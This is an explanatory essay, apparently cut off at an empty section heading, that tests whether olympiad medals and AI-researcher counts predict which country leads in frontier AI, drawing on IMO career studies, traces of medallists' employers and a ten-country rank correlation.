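# Does National Technical Talent Predict Who Leads in Frontier AI? The Evidence and What It Means for Safety Competition

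## What technical talent and AI leadership mean, and who leads now

Technical talent is the supply of people able to do original work in mathematics, computing or machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Politicians and journalists often rank countries by their number of olympiad medals, science degrees or research paper authors, and use the ranking to predict which country will lead in frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

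In 2026, China leads the United States on one measure of AI talent, but the strongest publicly released models all come from American companies. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, in Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), found that 41 per cent of authors with papers at a leading machine-learning conference worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. Two charts with similar figures had already spread across Chinese social media that summer, and many readers took them to mean that China had overtaken the United States in AI overall. The commentator Xi Chunying, writing in 虎嗅网's *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026) ("Has Chinese AI really overtaken America?"), objected that one chart covered only the employers of papers' first authors and the other only where top researchers took their first degrees. Xi thought both charts showed a real trend but did not support that conclusion.

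"Talent" and "leading" each cover several quantities, and these can move in different directions.

### People raised, people trained, people employed

The country that raises a gifted person may not be the one that trains them at university or employs them. The Chinese news portal Phoenix describes two such careers in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Kaiming He won a first prize in China's national physics olympiad, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and took a doctorate in Hong Kong. He and his co-authors then wrote the paper on residual networks, a design whose core idea is used in almost all generative AI, at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. He now holds a professorship at MIT and a post at Google DeepMind. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan, studied at Princeton and co-founded an American company. China raised both but trained only He, and the United States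 now employs both. The residual networks paper is also hard to credit to one country, because it was written in Beijing by employees of an American company.

In the researcher counts, "country of origin" means the country where a person earned their undergraduate degree, which need not be where they were born, so Li counts as American. A country's retention rate is the share of researchers from that country who now work there. The number of researchers a country employs is the number it trained times its retention rate, plus arrivals from elsewhere. Suppose country A trains 100 researchers and keeps 60, while country B trains 20, keeps 18 and attracts the 40 who left A. A has trained five times as many researchers as B but employs only two more, 60 to 58.

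The usual measures assess people at different points on this path, and two school contests come earliest. Each country sends at most six pupils to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where they work alone on three problems a day for two days and about half win a medal. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming equivalent, with at most four pupils per country. Because China and Iceland field IMO teams of the same small size, a medal table reflects the quality and coaching of a handful of pupils and gives little information about how many other able people their countries have.

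Students compete in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) a few years later. Three students from one university share a computer for five hours and try to solve as many programming problems as they can. The team represents its university regardless of its members' nationalities, so a win by foreign students counts for the country where they study.

Counts of working researchers mostly rely on the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a selective annual machine-learning conference. In 2025 it accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of those authors from first degree to current employer, using data from OpenReview, where authors submit papers and enter their own career histories (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

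Acceptance at NeurIPS is a high standard, but it measures publishing. The sample may never include an engineer who spends two years making a training run work at a company that keeps its methods secret, while it does include the fourth author of a paper on compressing small models. The comparison between countries also depends on how selective the measure is. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, figures 凤凰网 also reports. That is a ratio of more than three to one, compared with about six to five among the NeurIPS authors.

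### Four meanings of leading

Leading in AI usually means having the model that performs best on hard tasks, regardless of who can use it or what it costs to use. This meaning matters most in arguments about military advantage and catastrophic risk, because dangerous new abilities tend to appear first in the strongest models.

A country can also lead by having the best open-weight model. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can run it on their own machines without asking its maker. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, which also require the release of training data and code. Its timeline of important open-weight releases shows the lead shifting to China. Four of its eight entries for 2023 and 2024 are from the American company Meta, two are from Mistral in France and two are from DeepSeek in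 China. Nine of its ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese.

Research output, the third meaning, is the number and influence of published papers. China does very well on this measure. Peking University now heads the Carnegie ranking of institutions by leading researchers, which Google led in 2022. But when analysts measure talent by conference papers, talent will predict research output almost automatically, because both numbers come from the same list of authors. A harder test is whether talent predicts who builds the best model.

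Wide use is different again, and it doesn't require a national laboratory. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. A country could benefit greatly from AI in this way without training any models near the frontier.

### The standing in late 2026

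Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second at 62, up from its predecessor's 57, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. The order therefore depends on the test, but an American company leads on both.

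The best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score, using a scale built for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in open weights by roughly three months.

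Raschka's figure is biased in both directions. Moonshot's model was available for testing on 27 October, eight days before the company released the weights, so counting from the release makes the company look slightly slower than it was. In the other direction, Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag also grows daily until the next release, and it was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out.

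The choice of tests matters more than any of this. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its evaluations and moved 60 per cent of the index onto private test sets or held-out answers. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points under the old mix and by 12 under the new one. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came first on one of the nine evaluations, a test of work in a computer terminal, but it scored 34 per cent on a set of scientific research tasks, against the leader's 63. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks: open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train models on public tests, either on purpose or because the questions end up in the training data. If so, the private figures are the better guide to ability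 on new problems, and the three-month gap understates how far behind open models are.

The gap is also wider in cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, reports that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag across all abilities of four months for early 2026. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July. Its overall score was 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

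It is easier to estimate how far behind China is than whether it is catching up. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, measured a gap in cyber ability of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. But Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor. The forum post puts the gap at its smallest around DeepSeek-R1, which has the longest lag of these four by Raschka's method. These numbers support little more precision than a range of three to ten months, depending on the ability and the test. American laboratories also have far more compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, which complicates any comparison of these gaps with talent counts.

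The 27 models on Artificial Analysis' comparison chart for Claude Fable 5.2 come from eight American companies, seven Chinese companies, and one French company, Mistral. Counting by company nationality misses some work done elsewhere, since Google DeepMind's models count as American but its headquarters are in London. Still, South Korea has no company on the chart, even though one of its institutions is third in the Carnegie ranking.

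### What it takes to predict

If a measure correlates with success among people, that is only weak evidence that it does so among countries. Suppose that in every country one olympiad medallist in ten joins a frontier laboratory, compared with one ordinary graduate in a thousand. Country A has 300 medallists and country B has 100, but all the laboratories are in B, and they hire from abroad. B's laboratories then employ 30 medallists from A and 10 from B. A medal is an excellent signal for a recruiter, but ranking the countries by medallists would put A first even though B has all the laboratories. Statisticians call the error of assuming that a link between individuals also holds between groups the atomistic fallacy. The talent debate is prone to it because the most vivid evidence that talent matters comes from stories about individuals.

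Where countries with more technical talent do lead in AI, something else may explain the link. Rich countries can pay for both olympiad coaching and data centres, so medals and models could rise together without one causing the other. Population could have the same effect, because large countries have more graduates, companies and papers. Researchers usually correct for this by comparing countries of similar income or dividing by population. But training a frontier model takes a large team and a large budget in one place, so totals may matter where rates per head do not. A small country with superb schools could top a per-head table and never come near the frontier. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a war or a visa rule moves people for reasons unrelated to how promising they are, and researchers can see what changes in the places they leave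 and the places they go.

There are also few cases to test a measure against. If the contest for the best model is effectively between two countries, a measure chosen at random will rank the leader first half the time, so about five of ten unrelated measures will look like successful predictors. Matching the present leader is therefore weak evidence that a measure works. Stronger evidence comes mainly from predicting a change of leader before it happens.

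The conference counts have been put to one such test. In 2022, more NeurIPS authors worked in the United States than in China, and American laboratories also led in models. An analyst who took that match as a rule would have wrongly forecast from the 2025 count that China would lead in 2026. A defender of the rule can answer that people need time, so the 2025 authors may build the best models of 2030, and the narrow gap in open-weight models may be the first sign of this. That reply is reasonable only if the defender specifies the delay in advance, because otherwise no result could count against the rule.

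## Olympiad medallists followed through their careers

The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad publish the name, country and score of every participant, so researchers can look up what the teenagers who competed in the 1980s went on to do. Their scores predict careers in mathematics well. There is much less evidence about careers in AI, and most of it comes from one investor's search of the web.

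### From a score to a career in mathematics

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. They looked up doctorates in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database of more than 200,000 mathematicians, and counted papers and citations up to 2015 in MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's index. They also recorded who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a high honour in the field, and who had won a Fields Medal. Because the sample was chosen by participation in the contest rather than later success, it includes people who gave up mathematics at 18 as well as those who became professors.

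About 22 per cent of Olympiad participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, 1 per cent spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians and 0.2 per cent won a Fields Medal. The average score was 16 out of 42. After adjusting for country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. A ten-point advantage, a little less than one standard deviation, therefore corresponds to roughly 30 per cent more publications and 50 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones.

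These averages leave most of the variation between people unexplained. In an earlier draft of the same study, *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) calculated that scores alone accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations. A university that chose between two participants by their scores would pick the more productive mathematician somewhat more often than by tossing a coin.

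Some of the link between scores and research output exists because high scorers are more likely to choose mathematics as a career. Agarwal and Gaulé therefore looked separately at the 1,023 participants who had a mathematics doctorate. Among them, each extra point was still associated with about 2 per cent more publications and 4 per cent more citations. The association was slightly weaker, but still held, when they compared people who had competed in the same year and taken their doctorates at the same university.

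The advantage is largest for the rarest achievements. Agarwal and Gaule compared 145 gold medallists who had mathematics doctorates with about 9,000 people who earned theirs at ten leading universities between 1990 and 2010. The gold medallists were 50 times as likely to have won a Fields Medal. That estimate is based on very few winners, since only 0.2 per cent of the 4,710 participants, or nine or ten people, won the medal. But former IMO medallists also won 14 of the 26 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2018.

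American contests give a more mixed picture. *Young Math Talents in the U.S* (Lyu, 2025) followed prizewinners from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and found that gold medallists were more likely than those with honourable mentions to take higher degrees in mathematical fields and stay in academia. Among prizewinners in the Putnam, a contest for university students, it found no significant pattern by score or rank. Perhaps all Putnam prizewinners are so strong that small differences in rank are mostly luck.

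### Whether the medal itself helps

High scorers could have better careers for two reasons. The score may reflect ability the pupil already has, or success may itself help by giving the pupil confidence or a place at a better university. In the second case, two equally able pupils would have different careers because only one had a medal to put on an application. If this were the main reason, medals would predict careers but be weak evidence of talent.

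The way the IMO awards medals makes it possible to test whether a medal itself helps a career. The organisers set the cut-offs after the contest, and they differ from year to year, so participants can't aim for them. In 2000, gold required 30 points, silver 21 and bronze 11. Participants who scored 29 and 30 were almost equally good, but only the one with 30 won gold. If the medal itself helped, career outcomes would jump at the cut-off, whereas if only ability mattered, they would improve smoothly with score. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

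Agarwal and Gaulé pooled the gold, silver and bronze cut-offs and compared the careers of people just below and just above them. They fitted a line to each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. The gap was close to zero for all four outcomes: a mathematics doctorate, a doctorate from a top-ten department, publications and citations. Among people with the same medal, higher scorers still did better on all four outcomes in the gold and bronze groups, and on two of the four in the silver group.

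The medal itself seems to add little, and the score seems mostly to measure ability the pupil already had. That supports using contest results as a signal of individual talent, but the estimates are imprecise, so a medal could still have a modest effect. The test compares only people who had already reached the IMO, usually after years of practice and a national training camp, so it can't show whether the training made them better mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of the talent is innate. If a country won more medals by coaching its six team members harder, this result would give no reason to expect it to produce more good mathematicians.

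Prizes may have more effect at an earlier stage, when pupils are less sure of themselves. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) cites D. Moreira's study of Brazil's mathematics olympiad, in which an honourable mention raised the confidence of the winners and their schoolmates.

### Equal scores, unequal careers

Participants from poorer countries did no worse at the IMO than those from richer ones, and those from the poorest countries scored about three points higher. But in the published version of their study, Agarwal and Gaule report that participants from low-income countries went on to produce 34 per cent fewer publications and receive 56 per cent fewer citations than participants from high-income countries with the same score.

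Those two percentages are somewhat too large because Agarwal and Gaule took them directly from a regression on logarithms, a shortcut that is accurate only for small differences. The exact conversion gives 29 per cent fewer publications and 43 per cent fewer citations, which are still large gaps. These figures are also approximate, because Agarwal and Gaule added one to every count before taking logarithms, since many participants had published nothing and zero has no logarithm.

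Most of the gap in research output between participants from richer and poorer countries arises before research begins. Participants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics doctorate, when the average for high-income countries was 26 per cent. Agarwal and Gaulé estimate that coming from a low-income country reduced the chance of a doctorate as much as scoring 15 points fewer at the Olympiad. Among participants with doctorates, the differences in output between richer and poorer countries were small and mostly not statistically significant. The shortfall was in doctorates taken at home. Participants from poorer countries were no more likely to go abroad for a doctorate, so study abroad did not make up for the shortage of places in their own universities.

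Other explanations are possible. Pupils in poorer countries might train harder for the contest, in which case they would have lower ability than others with the same scores. Agarwal and Gaulé could check this only indirectly, but they found that participants from poorer countries were less likely to have competed more than once, which suggests they had less training. Some may have preferred better-paid work. Medallists from low-income and lower-middle-income countries were also about nine percentage points more likely to have no online trace, and it's hard to know whether they had unremarkable careers or successful ones that left no public record.

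Agarwal and Gaule estimated that if participants from low- and middle-income countries had been as productive in mathematics as those from high-income countries, IMO participants as a whole would have published about 10 per cent more papers and received about 17 per cent more citations. The estimate covers only people who reached the contest. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's population but provided 48 per cent of participants and 64 per cent of gold medallists, so many able teenagers elsewhere probably never competed.

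Yuret (2024), in *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, searched the web for the careers of 2,785 people who won medals between 1986 and 2005, and found that their chance of becoming an academic mathematician did not depend on their home country's income. In Agarwal and Gaulé's data, by contrast, medallists from low-income countries were 11 percentage points less likely to hold such a post. Age may explain part of the difference, since Yuret's medallists are on average a few years younger and Agarwal and Gaulé found that the low-income gap had narrowed over time, although not for gold medallists. A web search may also miss many of the people Agarwal and Gaulé found to be invisible online, and leaving them out would make poorer countries look better. Both studies found that medallists from richer countries go on to do better in academic research.

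Yuret also found that about half of the medallists ended up working abroad, usually after studying there. MIT alone educated more foreign medallists than any country except the United States. Agarwal and colleagues report that IMO medallists are more productive when they migrate to the United States. A country therefore cannot count on keeping its medallists' later research.

### Major science prizes

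Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang extended the method from mathematics to the rest of science. They listed 37,244 people from 141 countries who had competed in the international olympiads for mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics or biology between 1959 and 2022. They also listed the 2,124 people who won any of 126 major prizes between 2010 and 2023. These prizes included the Nobel Prizes, the Fields Medal and the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing. Of the winners, 107 (5 per cent) had competed in an olympiad.

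IMO participants won 82 per cent of the prizes that went to olympiad participants. They won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than informatics participants (10) or physics participants (9) won across all fields. Chemistry participants won one prize and biology participants none. One in 56 IMO gold medallists went on to win a major prize, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists.

These rates are far higher than those of graduates from the world's best universities, although the exact multiple is uncertain. The 2024 draft puts it at 70 in one place and 75 in another. The underlying rates are one in 56 for IMO gold medallists and about one in 4,150 for graduates of ten leading universities, a ratio of 74. The comparison slightly favours the olympiads because it covers people who competed up to 2003 but students who enrolled up to 2009, and the youngest students had less time to win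 anything.

A later version, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025), gives much larger figures. In it, olympiad medallists win 10 per cent of the most prestigious prizes, and 3 in 100 IMO gold medallists win one. Medallists win at 20 times the rate of graduates from top universities, up from 10 times in the earlier draft. One more year of prizes could not double the medallists' share, so the researchers must have changed the list of prizes, the period or the way they matched names. The new abstract gives percentages without counts, so the 2024 figures are easier to check. In both versions, medallists win far more prizes than their numbers would predict.

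Of the 2,124 prizewinners, 2,017 had never competed in an olympiad. This is partly because the contests were smaller when older prizewinners were at school. About 345 people took part across all subjects in 1985, compared with 1,800 in 2022, so the share of prizewinners who competed should rise as recent participants grow older. Still, 55 out of 56 IMO gold medallists won no major prize.

Doctorates show a similar pattern. Agarwal and colleagues looked up the 100 best scorers in each of the five olympiads in 2000 and found that 58 per cent had earned a doctorate, compared with about 1 per cent of Americans. The figure was 65 per cent for mathematics but only 46 per cent for informatics, the contest closest to the work of building AI. Programmers can get good jobs without a doctorate, which may explain the difference. If so, studies that measure success by doctorates and prizes will undercount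 the medallists most likely to be working on AI.

### Medallists in AI companies

The long-term studies could hardly have detected an effect on AI. Agarwal and Gaule's publication data cover only mathematics and end in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. Science prizes reward published discoveries, so, like counts of conference papers, they miss work that companies keep secret. Prizewinners do sometimes join AI companies. QbitAI's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) ("New Fields medallist announces the same day that he is joining OpenAI") reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who is joining OpenAI, won IMO gold medals for Canada in 2003 and 2004. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. But his Fields Medal was for a proof in pure mathematics, so it is no evidence of how well he will do in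 AI.

The best-known attempt to count medallists in AI companies is by Deedy Das. Menlo Ventures' *Deedy Das* lists him as a partner who invests in early-stage AI companies, and INSEAD's *Deedy Das* describes him as co-leader of a $100 million fund run with Anthropic. He therefore has a financial interest in one of the companies he counted. Evidence that brilliant people work at companies like those he backs could serve that interest, though this doesn't mean he miscounted.

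Das tried to trace everyone who had won a medal at the mathematics, informatics or physics olympiads over 25 years, about 18,000 people. He used AI to write a program that searched the web for each person, and it found about half of them, according to 听雨 (2026) in *IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪* ("Tracking 18,000 IMO and IOI medallists"). The Weibo user 美国创业者 (2026) reposted his summary in *世界上最聪明的孩子长大后都做了些什么* ("What the world's smartest children did when they grew up"). Of those who had graduated, 36 per cent were in academia, 22 per cent in software and technology, and 12 per cent in finance. Google was the largest employer with 6 per cent. The trading firm Jane Street came third with 47 medallists, OpenAI fifth with 38, and Anthropic had 15.

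In a separate count, *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up*, the pseudonymous blogger xquant traced IMO gold medallists by hand and found that OpenAI was among their top four employers by mid-2025, although it was much younger than the other firms on the list.

Das's percentages are harder to interpret than his counts. Huxiu's *那些IMO金牌的数学天才少年，20年后都怎么样了* (2026) ("What became of the young IMO gold medallists 20 years on") puts Google's total at 212. If that is 6 per cent of the group, the group has about 3,500 members, far fewer than the 9,000 or so people Das traced. He may have found a current employer for only some of them, or he may have revised the figures between publishing them in April and Huxiu's report in July.

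Even if Das missed as many medallists as he found, more than nine in ten employees at each company have never won an olympiad medal. Both companies employ well over 1,000 people. Thirty-eight medallists would be 3.8 per cent of a company with 1,000 employees and 0.8 per cent of one with 5,000. Anthropic's 15 would be 1.5 and 0.3 per cent at those sizes. Medallists probably make up a larger share of research teams than of sales or legal staff, but Das's summary doesn't separate them.

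Medallists are still far more common at these companies than in the general population. Around 130 million people are born each year, so 18,000 medallists over 25 years is about one person in 180,000. If 1 per cent of a company's staff have medals, medallists are nearly 2,000 times as common there as among people of the same age. Das makes a similar comparison when he says that medallists are 1,500 times as likely as the average person to become billionaires. But AI companies don't recruit from the general population, so it would be more useful to compare medallists with people who studied mathematics or computing at strong universities and never won a medal. The multiple would be much smaller.

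### Who is missing from the count

The half of the medallists whom Das could trace are unlikely to be typical. According to 听雨, the researcher Kareem Carr pointed out that successful people leave more traces online than people with ordinary careers. Das accepted the point but thought that the overall conclusion would still hold. He is probably right that medallists do unusually well, since Agarwal and Gaule found the same in a sample that included everyone. The bias matters more for estimates of how many medallists enter a particular industry. Someone who works at a famous AI company is easier to find than a schoolteacher, so the true share of medallists in AI is probably lower than the share among those he traced.

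A bigger problem for comparing countries is that Chinese medallists are almost absent from Das's data. He said he found Chinese names very hard to trace. Sharif University in Iran ranks third in his results, ahead of both Tsinghua and Peking University, even though China has come first in the IMO team ranking more often than any other country. His figures therefore can't show whether Chinese AI companies employ more or fewer medallists than American ones.

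Two smaller studies fill part of this gap. A user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, whose work 听雨 also describes, looked up all 43 people on China's IMO teams from 2006 to 2016. Thirty-nine took doctorates, 31 in mathematics and four in computer science. Twenty had academic posts, seven worked in quantitative finance and five at technology companies. Even if all five technology employees were building AI models, they would make up less than one in eight of the group. Among team members who left academia, Americans were more likely than Chinese to go straight into technology or finance after their first degree.

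The independent researcher Semona0x covered more years, tracing 254 people who won IMO medals for China or the United States between 2000 and 2025. According to Huxiu, 55 per cent of China's gold medallists from 2001 to 2015 now live in the United States and 33 per cent in China. For the 2021 to 2025 medallists, the share in the United States is only 20 per cent, which Huxiu takes as a sign that Chinese talent is returning. That seems premature, because the oldest of these medallists are in their early twenties and many Chinese medallists first go abroad for a doctorate, so the share could still rise a good deal.

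None of these counts include near misses. 听雨 mentions that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was in the training squad for the American physics olympiad team but was not selected for the final team. A medal count therefore leaves out the head of the company that had the highest-scoring public model in late 2026.

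## National contest results and degree counts compared with AI output

Olympiad scores are linked to later research for individuals. Ten countries are enough for a rough test of whether a similar link holds between nations and their AI models, and to show how easily the result changes.

### Ten countries ranked twice

Contest strength means a team's average place at the IMO in 2021 and 2023. Russia came second in 2021 and does not appear in the 2023 table, so its figure uses only the 2021 result. AI output means the number of notable models a country released in 2025, as given in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. The survey uses Epoch AI's hand-compiled list of models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or attracted many citations. A model counts towards a country's total if at least one author of the paper introducing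 it works at an institution there.

Stanford HAI charts only selected countries, so a country missing from the chart may still have had models. Romania almost certainly had none, because France and the United Kingdom account for both of Europe's models in 2025. The zeros for Russia, Vietnam and Iran are assumptions.

| Country | IMO place, 2021 | IMO place, 2023 | Average place | Contest rank | Notable models, 2025 | Model rank | Squared difference in rank |
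|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Russia | 2 | no team | 2 | 2 | none listed | 8.5 | 42.25 |
| South Korea | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| United States | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 50 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Canada | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Vietnam | 14 | 7 | 10.5 | 6 | none listed | 8.5 | 6.25 |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 13 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Romania | 27 | 4 | 15.5 | 8 | none listed | 8.5 | 0.25 |
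| Iran | 29 | 11 | 20 | 9 | none listed | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| France | 27 | 28 | 27.5 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Tied countries each get the average of the ranks they would fill. Canada, the United Kingdom and France tie for ranks 4, 5 and 6 for models, so each gets 5.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For these ten countries, the squared rank differences add up to 85.5, so the shortcut formula gives 1 − (6 × 85.5) / (10 × (10² − 1)) = 0.48. The shortcut is slightly off when countries tie, and the exact figure is 0.46.

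The United States and China account for much of that result. When the other eight countries are re-ranked from 1 to 8 without them, the squared differences in rank add up to 67. Spearman's rank correlation is then 1 − (6 × 67)/(8 × 63), which is 0.20, or 0.13 after the correction for ties. Among these eight countries, IMO rank barely predicts how many notable models a country produces.

Neither correlation is strong evidence. With ten cases, chance alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.65 or stronger, in either direction, less than one time in 20. With eight cases, the threshold is about 0.74. A rough 95 per cent interval around the 0.46 runs from −0.24 to 0.84, so the true link could be anything from mildly negative to very strongly positive. Small changes to the method also change the results substantially.

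| Version of the comparison | All countries | Without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Russia left out | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| One model each credited to Russia, Vietnam and Iran | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Japan, India, Israel and Singapore added, with no models | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Gold medals from 2017 to 2026 in place of team places | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Average team places from 2001 to 2005 | 0.34 | −0.33 |

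Treating Russia as a special case would make the correlation strong. A difference of three models, out of the 95 on Epoch AI's list for the year, would have nearly the same effect.

The comparison with the teams of 2001 to 2005 is probably the fairest of these, because their members were around forty in 2025 and could have built that year's models, whereas most pupils who competed in 2021 or 2023 were still students. From 2001 to 2005, Vietnam, Romania and Iran all placed well ahead of Canada, the United Kingdom and France, but of these six only the last three appear on the 2025 chart. Eight countries are too few to establish a negative link, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that medals predict AI output a generation later.

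### The countries that don't fit

Russia has the largest mismatch between contest results and AI output. Between 1993 and 2021 its IMO team finished below eighth only once. Its universities did even better in programming, which is closer to the work of building AI. Russian teams won nine ICPC world finals in a row, from the 2012 contest to the 2020 one, and St Petersburg State University won again in 2025. At the 2025 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a school contest that drew 300 contestants from 60 countries and territories, teams from Poland, Russia and Hungary took the first three places and a Vietnamese team came fourth (VietNamNet, 2025). None of those four countries appears on Stanford HAI's chart.

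In June 2022 Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, released the weights of a language model with 100 billion parameters, when few companies anywhere had published one of that size. Since then, war, emigration and restrictions on buying advanced chips have hindered Russian AI development. These setbacks could not have been predicted from the country's medal count, even if it is reasonable to argue that Russia had the talent and politics wasted it.

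Vietnam and Romania have had no comparable shock. Romania hosted the first IMO in 1959, won it in 1987 and 1996, and placed fourth in 2023, ahead of Canada and Japan. Both countries teach olympiad mathematics very well to a small number of pupils. Neither has a company able to pay for a large training run, and many of their best graduates can earn far more abroad.

France, by contrast, has done better in AI than its contest results would predict. Its IMO team came 27th and then 28th, yet it is home to Mistral, the only company from outside the United States and China on the Artificial Analysis chart described earlier. France has plenty of mathematicians, and more Fields medallists than any country except the United States. But French schools select their strongest students after 18, for two-year preparatory classes for the *grandes écoles*, when they are too old for the IMO, so the contest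 seems to miss French talent.

The United Arab Emirates is a starker case. Its six pupils scored 36 points out of a possible 252 in 2023 and came 84th. That year the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which topped a widely used ranking of open models. The institute had money and recruited many of its researchers from other countries, so a forecaster could not have predicted its success from the pupils' results.

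Even South Korea, which fits almost perfectly, does so because of one company. LG AI Research, part of the electronics group LG, made four of the country's five notable models. Without them, South Korea would have tied with France. A few companies also account for much of the American total, with 19 models from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 7 from Anthropic. National counts like these mostly reflect what a few companies decided to publish. They also give every notable model equal weight, whether or not it is near the frontier.

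### What six pupils can measure

The IMO ranks countries by adding up their team members' scores, so a country's rank depends heavily on who is on the team. Vietnam scored 118 points in 2024 and came 33rd, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*. It scored 188 and came ninth in 2025, then came fifth in 2026. The number of mathematically able Vietnamese cannot have changed much in two years. Two of the six pupils were on both the 2024 and 2025 teams, and their scores rose from 23 to 35 and from 21 to 34.

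The mathematician Neal Koblitz of the University of Washington describes how, after one poor year, people in Vietnam asked whether the money spent on training a team was being wasted. Koblitz warned against reading too much into a single disappointment, and the next results supported his view.

The margins between places are small. In 2026 Vietnam came fifth with 168 points. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) records the United Kingdom in equal eighth place with 163, level with North Korea in the IMO table. A full solution is worth seven points, so one more solved problem by one British pupil would have put the United Kingdom ahead of Vietnam. One member of the British team, Alex Chui, scored a perfect 42, about a quarter of the team's points.

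A team of six is a poor measure of how much talent a country has. Suppose that mathematical ability follows the same bell curve in two countries, one with a million pupils and the other with ten million. The smaller country has about 32 pupils more than four standard deviations above the average, and the larger has about 317. Each sends six to the contest. To be among the best six, a pupil must be about 4.4 standard deviations above average in the smaller country and about 4.9 in the larger one. The larger country has ten times as many highly able pupils, but its cutoff is only half a standard deviation higher, a gap that better coaching could plausibly close. An AI laboratory hires hundreds of researchers, so the whole group of 317 matters to it, but only six of them compete.

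Treating contest results as a measure of national talent assumes that each country finds its six best pupils, which none does. *USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) Winners*, from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), describes the selection process that the MAA runs in the United States. It starts with a contest open to schools, followed by two invitation-only rounds that lead to the national team. A pupil whose school doesn't offer the first contest will probably never be considered. North Korea can match the United Kingdom because a team needs only six strong pupils, and a state can produce them by searching hard and training intensively.

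The shortage of girls at the IMO is the clearest sign of how much selection leaves out. Girls made up 69 of the 630 contestants in 2025, or 11 per cent, according to the IMO's *Results*, and the Chinese, American and South Korean teams of 2023 were all boys. Koblitz lists this imbalance first among his criticisms of the contest. Because the contest barely samples half the population, its results cannot be a good estimate of how much talent a country has.

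### Degrees and doctorates

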